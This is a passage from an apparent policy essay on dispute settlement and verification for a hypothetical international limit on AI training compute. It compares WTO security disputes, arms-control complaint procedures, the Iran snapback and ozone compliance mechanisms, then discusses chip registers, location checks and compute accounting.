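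No panel has yet interpreted the heading on military supplies. Kentaro Ikeda, a legal scholar whose work Jaffe discusses, has proposed asking how likely an item is to reach a military establishment, how sensitive and widely used it is, and whether there is military tension. Advanced chips could easily meet that test, because the same chip can train a translation system or a system for choosing targets. When Czechoslovakia complained about US export licences in 1949, it warned that practically everything could contribute to a country's "war potential". The other governments sided with the United States by 17 votes to 1.

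China may also want to keep the exception broad for its own use. It restricts exports of minerals with military applications, and in the Ukraine case it urged the panel to use "extreme caution" and respect a member's "sole discretion" over its security interests. If China won a ruling against US chip controls, its own mineral controls could become easier to challenge. This motive is a guess, but a ruling would have done little for China anyway, because the United States could have appealed it to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case.

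The complaint had no obvious effect. The United States responded in writing, but it set out a legal position and did not justify the restrictions on particular chips. US officials were already giving reasons for the controls in public, such as slowing China's military modernisation. The controls became stricter while the case was pending.

The United States relaxed its licensing policy for some chips in January 2026. Commercial pressure was a more likely cause than China's WTO complaint. China accounted for 29% of global chip sales in 2023 (US Semiconductor Industry Association, 2024), so American manufacturers had good reason to seek access to that market even without a complaint.

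### South Korea's complaint about chipmaking chemicals

South Korea took its complaint against Japan, DS590, one stage further. In 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they forced to work during Japan's colonial rule. The Korea Times' *Korea to halt WTO dispute settlement process on Japan's export curbs* (2023) describes the trade restrictions Japan then imposed as apparent retaliation.

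In July 2019 Japan stopped allowing exporters to use bulk licences for three chemicals that South Korean companies needed to make chips and displays. Exporters now had to apply for individual licences. Japan also removed South Korea from its "white list" of countries with simpler export procedures. The case then proceeded as follows:

1. South Korea asked for consultations in September 2019. It later suspended the case while the two governments talked.
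2. It resumed the case in June 2020 and asked for a panel. The United States told the other WTO members that security-based measures were unsuitable for adjudication and urged the two countries to settle the matter elsewhere, according to antidumping.vn's *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries*.
3. On 29 July 2020 the members established a panel. Japan called South Korea's choice of the WTO over diplomacy "regrettable", the South China Morning Post reported.
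4. On 6 March 2023, with no ruling yet, South Korea said it would halt the case ahead of talks on lifting the restrictions.
5. On 16 March, after three days of talks, Japan agreed to restore bulk licences for the three chemicals. South Korea then withdrew its complaint. The two sides left the white list for further discussion.

In *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023), Japan's trade ministry, METI, attributed its decision to South Korea's improved export controls and its plan to withdraw the WTO complaint. The complaint therefore gave Seoul something to offer. It had not been enough on its own to change Japan's position, since the restrictions stayed in place for more than two and a half years after WTO members established the panel.

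Improved relations between Japan and South Korea probably mattered more. Asia Economy's *Japan Unlocks Three Key Semiconductor Materials... South Korea "Withdraws WTO Complaint"* links the result to that improvement and to a summit. A WTO panel could not have settled the argument over forced labour, which diplomats could at least discuss alongside trade.

The dispute also hurt companies in both countries. Jaffe cites research by Ryo Makioka and Hongyong Zhang, who found that the controls sharply reduced trade in the affected chemicals between Japan and South Korea, while both countries traded more with the United States. Even without the WTO complaint, these losses and the thaw in relations might well have produced the same result, perhaps with South Korea making some other concession in place of the withdrawal.

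Japan's stated reason may also have helped. Japan had questioned the quality of South Korea's export controls, so South Korea could strengthen them, and Japan could then change course without admitting that it had retaliated over the court ruling. A stated reason can help in this way even if it is partly a pretext. The reason the United States gave in DS615 left China much less room to respond in this way, because China could not give up its military modernisation to meet US export-control concerns.

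### Trading chips for minerals

The United States and China have made more progress by bargaining directly. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for the latest U.S. chip controls. In September 2025 the Trump administration expanded its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. According to Jaffe, by early November the United States had agreed to suspend that expansion for a year in exchange for China reducing the controls it had placed on critical minerals in 2024 and 2025.

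The whole exchange took little more than a month, while China's WTO complaint had been pending for almost three years. In Jaffe's account, the complaint played no part in the deal. China's control over minerals that American manufacturers needed gave it leverage it lacked at the WTO.

The United States, the European Union and Japan once challenged China's export restrictions on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum at the WTO. Jaffe notes that the security exception played no part in that case, even though the materials have military uses. Governments are now much more willing to describe similar restrictions as security measures.

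The 2025 deal was temporary, and it did not stop the United States from extending its controls to rented computing power in November 2026. Also, only a state with something the other side needs can bargain this way. Malaysia, which depends heavily on the American market, could not expect the same result from threatening to withhold minerals.

A government that suspends a security measure in return for a concession invites doubts about whether the measure was necessary. It can reasonably answer that its supply of critical minerals can also be a security interest, and that giving up one safeguard to obtain another may be sensible. A tribunal applying the panel's test from the Ukraine case would probably accept that answer, because the test leaves it to the government to decide whether a measure is necessary.

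### Does the exception leave the clause empty?

DS615 gives the best support for the view that security exceptions make a dispute-settlement clause ineffective. The exporting government invoked national security, the complainant never requested a panel, and the restrictions grew. In another case, a panel did review a security claim, but Russia satisfied the panel by only hinting at its reasons. If governments can meet the standard that easily, a right to review does little to make them explain their actions.

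The case for a reviewable exception rests mainly on Saudi Arabia's partial defeat and the US losses in 2022. These rulings show that panels will reject a security claim when there is no emergency or the restriction is not connected to it. They may also influence governments that care more about their legal reputation than the United States does, or that expect to need the same rules against another state. None of the disputes described here shows a government abandoning a planned restriction because it feared such a ruling.

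The panel in the Ukraine case observed that governments had generally shown restraint, mostly invoking the emergency heading during armed conflicts and acute crises. Fear of review can explain at most part of this restraint, because no panel had yet decided that it could review such claims. Governments may also have worried that others would copy a loose use of the exception.

A reviewable exception seems worth having, but it solves only part of the problem. The steel and aluminium cases show this most clearly, because the complainants overcame the exception and still could not get the tariffs removed. In the deterrence calculation, a narrow exception protects r, the chance of an adverse finding, but does not raise e, the chance that a penalty follows.

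### Writing an exception for compute

A general security exception would fit a compute agreement badly. Most trade disputes have nothing to do with security, so the exception leaves most of a trade treaty's rules intact. But a compute limit exists because governments think very capable AI models affect their security, so B could plausibly invoke such an exception for almost any large training run. Copying the GATT heading on military supplies would be especially risky, because B could say its armed forces might use the finished model.

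The drafters would need to name much narrower circumstances and state who decides whether they exist. The text might read: "A party may exceed the limit if it considers this necessary to defend itself in an armed conflict. The tribunal shall decide whether the conflict exists and whether the training run plausibly relates to it." B would keep its discretion over necessity, but it could not treat a general rivalry with A as an emergency. Stating the tribunal's role would also avoid the argument over the words "which it considers", which governments took more than 70 years to bring before a panel.

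Several other provisions would help:

- B has to give written notice before training starts, stating the threat, the amount of compute and how long it will need the exception. This would prevent a repeat of Russia's "hypothetical" emergency, and A could object while there was still something to stop.
- B has to show sensitive evidence to the tribunal in a closed session. Article XXI lets a government withhold information that it considers harmful to its security, and Russia relied on this when it refused to explain itself further. The Ukraine panel had special rules for confidential business information, but military secrets would need stronger ones.
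- The tribunal first decides whether B has exceeded the limit, and only then considers the exception. The panel in the Ukraine case looked at the exception first, whereas later panels started with the alleged breach. Starting with the breach produces a public finding on the facts even if the exception excuses B.
- The other parties can ask for compensation even when B has used the exception properly. The US delegate suggested in 1947 that a country harmed by a lawful security measure should be able to seek redress. Under a compute agreement, B might accept a lower limit on its later training runs. Letting A exceed the limit too would be simpler, but it could destroy the agreement.

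Powerful states would be hard to persuade to sign. USTR said in 2022 that the United States "will not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels", and it would probably object even more to a tribunal that ruled on its most advanced AI models. Negotiators might have to settle for a tribunal that only establishes facts, such as the size of a training run and whether it matches B's notice. B still couldn't decide everything for itself, but it could make a false security claim and finish its model before the tribunal answered, unless the agreement also required it to wait.

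## Default rules and complaints that do not depend on a rival state

The default rule determines whether B has to wait for the tribunal before it starts training. Delay helps B if it may go ahead until somebody stops it, but helps A if B may not start until the tribunal has answered. The same choice comes up at every stage of a dispute, including when members cannot agree and when the accused state stays away. Who may start the procedure also matters, because a good default is no use if the only states allowed to complain prefer not to.

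### Consensus for and against

Under the WTO's default rule, which lawyers call negative consensus, only a unanimous membership can reject a ruling. In 1995 it replaced the GATT rule that let a single objection block a ruling. It also applies when a member asks for a panel.

Under GATT's old default rule, losing governments could block rulings, but they often let them through because they wanted others to do the same when they won. The default therefore did the most damage when the loser cared more about the case than about the system. A government would probably feel that way about a ruling against its country's most advanced AI model.

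Other WTO default rules deal with a government that stalls. If it does not answer a request for consultations within 10 days, the complainant can ask for a panel immediately. If the two sides cannot agree on panellists within 20 days, either can ask the director-general to choose them.

The drafters left one serious gap, because members still need an ordinary consensus to appoint Appellate Body judges. The United States could therefore weaken negative consensus by withholding its agreement to appointments, without having to attack the rule itself.

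### Biological weapons complaints

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of violating it can ask for a meeting of all the parties under Article V, or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI.

A state can get an Article V meeting fairly easily, but getting an answer is harder. *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations*, UNIDIR's 2022 account of the procedure, explains that in 1986 the parties recognised each state's right to request a meeting. In 1991 they set a 60-day deadline for holding it. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of releasing a crop pest over its territory. Each government had 30 minutes to present its case, and 13 states later sent written observations. After six months, the final report said that no definitive conclusion had been possible, partly because of the technical complexity and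 the time that had passed.

According to the UN Library Geneva, states have invoked this procedure only twice. The second was in June 2022, when Russia alleged that US-supported laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes the allegations as an escalation of a decade-old disinformation campaign. After the meeting, Russia took its complaint to the Security Council, becoming the first state to use Article VI.

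Russia proposed a commission of all 15 Council members, which would have had 28 days to investigate and report. Such a proposal needs nine votes and no veto, as Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) explains. The meeting record, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), shows that only Russia and China voted for the commission. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Any one of the three votes against could have vetoed a proposal that had nine votes, but this one was seven short and would have failed without them.

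The result could have been different if investigations went ahead by default unless three quarters of the Council voted against them. Stopping the one Russia sought would then have taken 12 votes, and only three members voted no. Some of those that abstained would presumably have voted no under that rule, since Mexico, Ireland, Albania and Norway all said that Russia had offered no credible evidence. But members would have had to organise themselves to stop an investigation that few of them wanted.

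A default that favours the complainant therefore also favours a complainant acting in bad faith. At the meeting, Mexico argued that Russia could not be both judge and jury on the commission, and Norway objected that the complaining state had drafted the resolution on its own complaint. These objections suggest a way to limit abuse: a compute agreement could make investigations easy to start but prevent both the accuser and the accused from running them.

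### A challenge inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, comes close to the default in that example. Any party can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a site where it suspects a breach. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends inspectors unless its Executive Council stops them. Stopping them takes a three-quarters majority, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. The Council has 12 hours to decide and may block a request only if it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

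The Council has 41 members, so blocking an inspection takes 31 votes. Absences and abstentions therefore have the same effect as votes to let the inspection proceed. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that the Council approved a decision against Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. Those 29 votes would have been two short of the number needed to block an inspection.

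The accused state cannot refuse a challenge inspection, though it can negotiate over what the inspectors see and keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. No state is known to have requested one in almost 30 years, although on paper the procedure is one of the strongest in arms control.

States have suspected violations without requesting an inspection. In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for one. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed several sites within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection instead, and questions why it chose one of its targets.

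Accusers probably hold back for several reasons. They may have to reveal intelligence, and the accused state may respond by requesting an inspection of one of their own sites. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state appears innocent, even if it moved the evidence before they arrived. The default removes none of these risks, because the accuser faces them however the Council votes.

States have also had an alternative to challenge inspections. The International Peace Institute (2017) explains that the OPCW's director-general can start an investigation when there are serious allegations of chemical weapons use, and that a team can leave within 24 hours. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out chemical attacks in March 2017, and no state had to request a challenge inspection for them to do so. The finding also means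 that the right to request one had not deterred Syria.

The director-general has narrower powers when there has been no attack. The Washington think tank FDD (2021) notes that neither the director-general nor the OPCW can request an investigation of a suspicious site on their own authority. A secret training run resembles a hidden stockpile more than an attack, since it may leave no victims and no public evidence. If a compute agreement copied the chemical rules, an official who suspected B would have to wait for a state willing to accuse it.

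### How the Iran snapback worked

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave complainants a stronger weapon. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. To keep the threat of sanctions alive, they used a snapback, a default rule under which suspended penalties return unless a body votes to keep them suspended. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), which has the deal attached, sets out these steps:

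1. A participant that thinks another is breaking its commitments takes the matter to a joint commission of the participants, which has 15 days to resolve it.
2. If the commission fails, foreign ministers can have another 15 days. Either side can also ask a three-member advisory board for a non-binding opinion.
3. The commission has up to five more days to consider that opinion.
4. A complainant that is still dissatisfied can stop carrying out its own commitments. It can also notify the Security Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
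5. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one after 10 days, the Council's president has to do so.
6. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return at the end of the 30 days, unless it decides otherwise.

The whole procedure should take no more than 65 days, although the participants can extend the early stages by consensus.

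The fifth step reversed the effect of the veto. Normally, China or Russia could protect Iran by vetoing new sanctions. Under the snapback, Iran kept its sanctions relief only if a resolution passed, so the United States, the United Kingdom or France could restore the sanctions alone by vetoing it. The complainant did not have to prove anything to a tribunal. It only had to believe that the breach was significant.

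Iran had much less to gain from the procedure. It could also complain, but the only penalty was sanctions on Iran. Its real remedy was to stop complying, and Iran said, in a statement noted in the resolution, that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds for doing so. Reimposing sanctions was therefore likely to end the agreement they were supposed to protect.

If nobody had used the snapback by 18 October 2025, the Council would close the Iranian nuclear file that day and the power to restore the sanctions would lapse.

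### The disputed American attempt

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, but in August 2020 it notified the Security Council that Iran was in breach. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, it argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant. On this view, leaving a non-binding political deal could not remove a right that a binding resolution had given it.

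According to a memo published by Just Security (2020), nearly every Council member thought the United States had lost its right to start the snapback. The only exception it names, besides the United States, is the Dominican Republic. The Council's president also thought the right was lost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). On 19 September the United States announced that the sanctions were back. The UN Secretary-General wrote the same day that he could not proceed because of the uncertainty. The Biden administration dropped the claim that sanctions were back in February 2021.

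Although nobody had voted to stop the snapback, the sanctions did not return in practice. An automatic rule needs officials to carry it out, and they have to agree that someone with the right to start it has done so. The drafters could have avoided the dispute by adding a sentence on whether a state that leaves the deal keeps its right to complain.

### What the unused threat achieved

Iran broadly kept to the main nuclear limits from January 2016, when the UN sanctions ended, until mid-2019. The threat of a snapback may have helped, but Iran was also getting the sanctions relief it had bargained for, which gave it a good reason to comply anyway.

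The order of events suggests that sanctions relief mattered more than the threat of snapback. American sanctions returned in 2018, and from July 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, verified that Iran was exceeding some of the limits. The European governments could still start a snapback throughout this period, but Iran now benefited less from staying in the deal.

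France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the JCPOA's dispute procedure on 14 January 2020. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows that the participants extended the first 15-day stage within ten days, then indefinitely on 4 February. The deadlines were meant to stop the accused state from stalling, but they could not do so when the complainants also wanted more time.

The three governments had reasons to wait. They could use the snapback only once, and Iran had said in advance how it would respond. Iranian officials later suggested that Iran might also leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it has promised not to build nuclear weapons. Because American sanctions were already in place, the UN sanctions would have added less pressure than the negotiators expected in 2015. As a deterrent, the snapback made a penalty likely once somebody complained, but a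 complaint remained unlikely.

Meanwhile the breaches grew despite the threat. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), the three governments said that by August 2025 Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 8,400 kilograms, over 40 times the agreed limit. Iran had enriched some of it to 60% purity, when the deal allowed 3.67% and weapons need about 90%.

The threat had more visible effects as its expiry date approached. France, Germany and the United Kingdom offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They started the snapback on 28 August, in time to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October. On 10 September the IAEA announced an agreement with Iran on how to resume cooperation.

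The timing suggests that the snapback led to that agreement, but Iran also had other reasons to negotiate, because Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June. The agreement set no deadlines for Iran, and nobody could have checked before the 30 days ended whether Iran was carrying it out. At most, the record supports the conclusion that the threat won a limited promise once Iran had reason to believe the threat.

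### The sanctions return, but the monitors do not

On 19 September 2025 the Council voted on keeping the sanctions lifted, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. A Chinese and Russian proposal to extend the deadline by about six months failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. The reversed default worked as its drafters intended, because China and Russia had no resolution to veto.

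They disputed the result instead. According to the Congressional Research Service, China, Russia and Iran wrote in October that the three European governments had lost the right to complain by breaking their own commitments. They also argued that the Europeans had not completed the deal's dispute procedure. The texts leave some room for this argument. Resolution 2231 only "encourages" participants to use the procedure, but under the deal a complainant is expected to describe its efforts to exhaust it. The Europeans started the procedure in 2020 but never formally completed it.

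Restoring the sanctions also brought back a committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to report on evasion. Appointments to both required agreement. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the committee still had no chair in September 2026 and could do no work. China and Russia had also rejected eight candidates for the panel.

On 17 September the United States asked the Council to renew the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, but China and Russia could now use their ordinary vetoes and blocked the proposal. According to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*, the Council had never approved any members for the panel. France was considering a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one several governments set up after Russia ended expert monitoring of North Korea in 2024.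 Massoud (2026), in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, reported in October that Washington also wanted a new body.

In *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate*, Sarah MacIntosh, the British ambassador to the UN, told the General Assembly that the sanctions still bind every member state. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* reports a letter of 2 December in which Iran says that resolution 2231, and everything based on it, expired in October 2025. Governments that want to trade with Iran can point to two permanent members of the Security Council that say no UN sanctions are in force.

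The penalty also has not restored compliance so far. Siasat reports that inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium since the strikes of June 2025, including about 441 kilograms at up to 60% purity. One automatic step depended on later steps that were not automatic, as with the WTO's missing judges. If a compute agreement had a snapback, its monitoring staff should be in place before it is triggered and should stay unless the parties vote to remove them.

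### When the accused state stays away

An accused state may also refuse to take part. Under Article 53 of the ICJ's Statute, the other side can then ask the Court to decide in favour of its claim. Before doing so, the Court must satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is "well founded in fact and law".

Arbitration under the law of the sea convention follows a similar rule, and the convention also prevents the absent state from blocking the creation of a tribunal. If that state does not choose an arbitrator within 30 days, the complainant can ask the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to appoint one.

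China tested these rules when it refused to take part in a case that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea in January 2013. The president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea appointed an arbitrator on China's behalf. The arbitrators treated a paper China had published as an objection to their jurisdiction and held a separate hearing on it. They also appointed their own experts. In July 2016 they ruled that China's claim to historic rights over resources in much of the sea had no legal basis, and that it had unlawfully interfered with Philippine fishing. China called the award "null and void" and kept the artificial islands it had built.

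Russia also stayed away when the Netherlands sued it over the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-registered Greenpeace ship. Russian forces had seized the ship in September 2013 after a protest at an oil platform and detained the 30 people on board. The case then went as follows:

1. The Netherlands started arbitration on 4 October, and later that month asked the law of the sea tribunal for an urgent order.
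2. On 22 November the tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and everyone on board in return for a bond of €3.6 million.
3. Russia did not accept the order. Its courts granted the detainees bail around the same time, a general amnesty in December ended their prosecution, and Russia released the ship in 2014.
4. The arbitrators ruled against Russia in 2015, and in 2017 they set compensation at about €5.4 million plus interest.
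5. In 2019 the two governments settled, and Russia paid €2.7 million.

Russia therefore did much of what the tribunal had ordered without admitting that it had to. The case may have influenced Russia, but so may the publicity and the Winter Olympics it was about to host. China had far more at stake in the South China Sea, and its absence did it little harm that it was not willing to accept.

The urgent order is the most useful part of this for compute. It took about a month, whereas the South China Sea case took three and a half years. A tribunal that could order B to pause within a month might act before a four-month training run finished.

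Evidence would be harder to obtain, because the records of a training run may exist only inside B's data centre. If A has to prove its claim and B neither appears nor hands over the records, the safeguard in Article 53 could protect B even if it broke the agreement. The drafters could let the tribunal draw conclusions against a party that withholds its records, or make withholding them a breach in itself.

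### Letting a secretariat or the struggling state start

The procedures described so far all depend mainly on one state accusing another. The ozone-layer treaties offer an alternative alongside an ordinary dispute-settlement clause.

The clause is in the Vienna Convention of 1985 and covers the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Parties can accept arbitration or the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, but few have. If two parties have not accepted the same procedure, either can demand conciliation, whose outcome binds neither. No state is known to have used any of these procedures.

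The Montreal Protocol's non-compliance procedure, which the parties adopted provisionally in 1990 and finalised in 1992, has been busy by comparison. It can start in any of three ways:

- A party reports its doubts about another party, with supporting information.
- The secretariat notices a possible breach while preparing its reports and asks the party to explain. If the party does not resolve the matter within about three months, the secretariat passes it to a committee of ten parties.
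- A party reports that it cannot comply despite its best efforts.

A party under examination may sit on the committee, but it cannot take part in writing the recommendations about itself. All the parties then decide what to do. They can offer technical help or money, issue a warning, or suspend some of the state's rights under the protocol, such as certain trading rights.

The third route mattered most in 1995, when Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Poland and Bulgaria told the other parties that they expected to miss the deadline for phasing out several chemicals. The parties supported international funding for Russia but tied it to progress, and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals. Russia objected to those terms, but it stopped making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals involved, by the end of 2000, with foreign money to close the factories.

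States usually have little reason to report themselves. Russia had reason to because it needed help and the other parties were likely to notice the missed deadline anyway. A government with too few engineers to monitor its data centres might also report itself under a compute agreement, particularly if the agreement offered help for reporting early and penalised hiding the problem. But a government that had secretly trained a model for military advantage would not report itself.

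The secretariat's route deals with a different problem, a state's reluctance to complain when that could offend an ally or expose a spy. Officials who check every party's figures against the same list do not have that worry. A missing report can be enough to start an inquiry, so failing to report can count against a state.

In *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties*, Foster and Voigt (2024) compare procedures of this kind with international courts. They find the procedures cheaper and faster, and think they can help prevent harm, whereas a court can usually only remedy it afterwards. They consider the procedures especially suitable when all parties share an interest in compliance, as the parties would with a limit meant to keep everyone safe. The drawbacks are that the outcomes are not legally binding, seldom lead to punishment, and need more follow-up than a court's ruling.

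A secretariat also can't act on a breach it doesn't know about. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, which official figures had not revealed. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities tightened enforcement and the emissions fell. The scientists could detect the emissions from other countries because CFCs drift through the atmosphere. A hidden AI training run could not be detected by sampling the air in this way.

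| Procedure | Default if nobody acts or members disagree | Who can start it | Main deadline | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT ruling | No effect without consensus | A member | No firm limit for most of its history | Often used, though losers could block rulings |
| WTO ruling | Takes effect unless all members reject it or a party appeals | A member | Consultations of up to 60 days, then normally six months for a panel | Often used, but appeals now leave rulings in limbo |
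| Biological weapons consultation | Meeting takes place, but may reach no conclusion | Any party | 60 days to hold the meeting | Twice, in 1997 and 2022 |
| Biological weapons complaint | No investigation without nine votes and no veto | Any party | None | Once, in 2022, when the Council rejected it |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council object | Any party | 12 hours to block it | No known request |
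| Iran snapback | Sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted | A state taking part in the deal | 30 days, after up to 35 days of talks | Failed in 2020; restored sanctions in 2025, though some states dispute this |
| Law of the sea arbitration with one side absent | Case continues, but the complainant must still prove its claim | The complaining state | 30 days for the accused state to choose an arbitrator | Rulings against China and Russia |
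| Ozone dispute-settlement clause | Non-binding conciliation unless both sides have accepted the same tribunal | A party to the dispute | None for starting a case | No known use |
| Ozone non-compliance procedure | Unanswered questions go to a committee, but the parties decide on measures | Another party, the secretariat or the struggling state | About three months to reply | Regularly used, including by states reporting themselves |

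## How verification supplies the evidence a complaint needs

In the compute example, A became suspicious because B's largest data centre drew more power than its declared training run should need. That gives A a reason to ask questions, but it would not win a case. B could say the extra power went to serving users of a finished model or to work unrelated to AI, and A cannot rule out either explanation from outside the data centre. A tribunal would want to know what the chips were computing, and it would have to give B a chance to answer the evidence.

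### Detection, attribution and proof

Detection means that A has good reason to believe someone trained a model above the limit. Attribution means connecting that training run to B. Proof means convincing people who have no particular reason to trust A, such as judges or the other parties.

Even a clear breach can be hard to attribute. Suppose a company from C owns the data centre in B and rents it to a customer from a fourth country. B's government may have ordered the run, tolerated it or known nothing about it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest using reporting duties to find out. The data centre's owner and the host government should normally notice a forbidden run before an international inspector does. Suspicion falls on the customer if they report it, and on the owner and government if they don't. An agreement could also make each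 state answerable for every large data centre on its territory, so that A would only have to prove where the run took place.

A violation is harder to prove if A's best evidence is secret. Disclosing an intercepted message could reveal how A listens to B's officials, and disclosing a leaked document could identify the employee who copied it. If A were willing to show its evidence in only half of the cases it detected, B's expected loss in the deterrence calculation would halve, and even the stronger procedure would no longer deter B.

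A can avoid this problem by using its secret information only as a lead. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. In a compute agreement, A would only need to use its information to persuade the inspectors to look, and they could then collect evidence that A can show to anyone. If B refuses to let them in, the agreement could treat the refusal as a breach, which A can prove without revealing its secret information.

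### First signals

A's first hint will probably come from intelligence, satellite images or public information such as news reports. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues think that methods A can use without B's cooperation reveal B's activities only in broad terms. A might learn, for instance, that B is investing heavily in chips or power stations.

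Satellites can spot a data centre being built. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that images would show whether a centre is for AI, or always distinguish it from other industrial buildings. Searching for secret data centres might work if only those with more than about 50,000 AI chips mattered. For smaller centres, they advise inspectors to track the chips instead.

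### Finding and counting the chips

Chips are easier to follow than buildings because so few places make them. Scher and Thiergart put the number of factories that produce the most advanced ones at fewer than 20. They describe a system that needs little new technology:

1. Every owner of AI chips registers how many it has and where they are, and updates the register after a sale.
2. Manufacturers and shippers record each transfer of a new chip, from the factory to the data centre.
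3. Inspectors visit the data centre and compare a random sample of chips with the register.
4. Cameras and jointly monitored entrances show whether chips leave or arrive between visits.

The sample can be small. If 5% of the chips on B's register were missing, an inspector who looked for 60 chips chosen at random from it would have about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing.

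A tribunal could use this evidence easily, since a list of serial numbers reveals nothing about B's models. It would show that B had broken the registration rules, but not that anyone had used the missing chips for training, so the agreement should make an unexplained gap a breach in itself.

Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely, by having servers at known places send it a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second is at most about 150 kilometres away. Combining the times from several servers gives a rough position. Each chip needs a secret digital key to prove that the reply is its own, and Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether today's chips protect those keys well enough against a determined state.

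### The American chip-location bill

The United States may soon require companies to keep track of exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but accounts of that version differ. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, it did not force companies to build in location tracking and accepted some existing business practices as security measures. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, relying on a press release from a House committee on China, says it required the Commerce Department to introduce location verification.

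By November the Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to include it in the final version too, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but it was not yet law. Eastland says the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or "inventory monitoring" for advanced chips sent abroad. That wording would leave the department considerable discretion, because an inventory can be little more than a company's own list.

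Nvidia belonged to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That same week, Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of Nvidia's processors so that the US government can audit them. The requirement covers "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

This could become a large practical test of location checks, but it is a national system whose records would help the United States enforce its own export rules. To use those records in an international case, Washington would have to share them, and the accused state would have to be able to check software that an American company wrote. A compute agreement would need a register that all the parties can examine.

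### Checking what the chips computed

Inspectors who have found all of B's chips still don't know how B used them, because training a model and answering its users both consist of basic arithmetic. The usual proposal is "compute accounting", in which inspectors add up the chip time that B can explain, then check whether the rest would have been enough for a forbidden training run.

For example, 10,000 chips running for 100 days provide 24 million chip-hours. B shows that 15 million went into permitted work, and that the chips that supplied another 6 million could not have taken part in a large training run. That leaves 3 million, so if a run above the limit would take at least 8 million, B could not have done one in this data centre. The inspectors would have to repeat the calculation for all of B's data centres together, since one run can use several.

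Power meters provide one kind of evidence, but their readings alone are hard to interpret. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector first get temporary access to the code, watch B's chips do approved work, and record the pattern of power use. After that, the inspector would check only the meters and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. Meters are also imprecise. If a measurement could be off by 10%, no tribunal could be confident that a run was 5% over the limit, so the drafters should allow for that margin when they set the limit.

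Inspectors could also check the connections between chips. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a model that answers questions sends out little more than text. B could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and equipment without seeing any code. However, slow connections could also hamper permitted services that handle images or video, and new training methods may need less communication.

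Baker and colleagues also discuss devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips. These could reveal much more than a power meter, but the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips.

### Re-running part of a declared run

The most informative check is to repeat some of the work:

1. During training, B regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, along with the data, code and settings needed to continue from that point.
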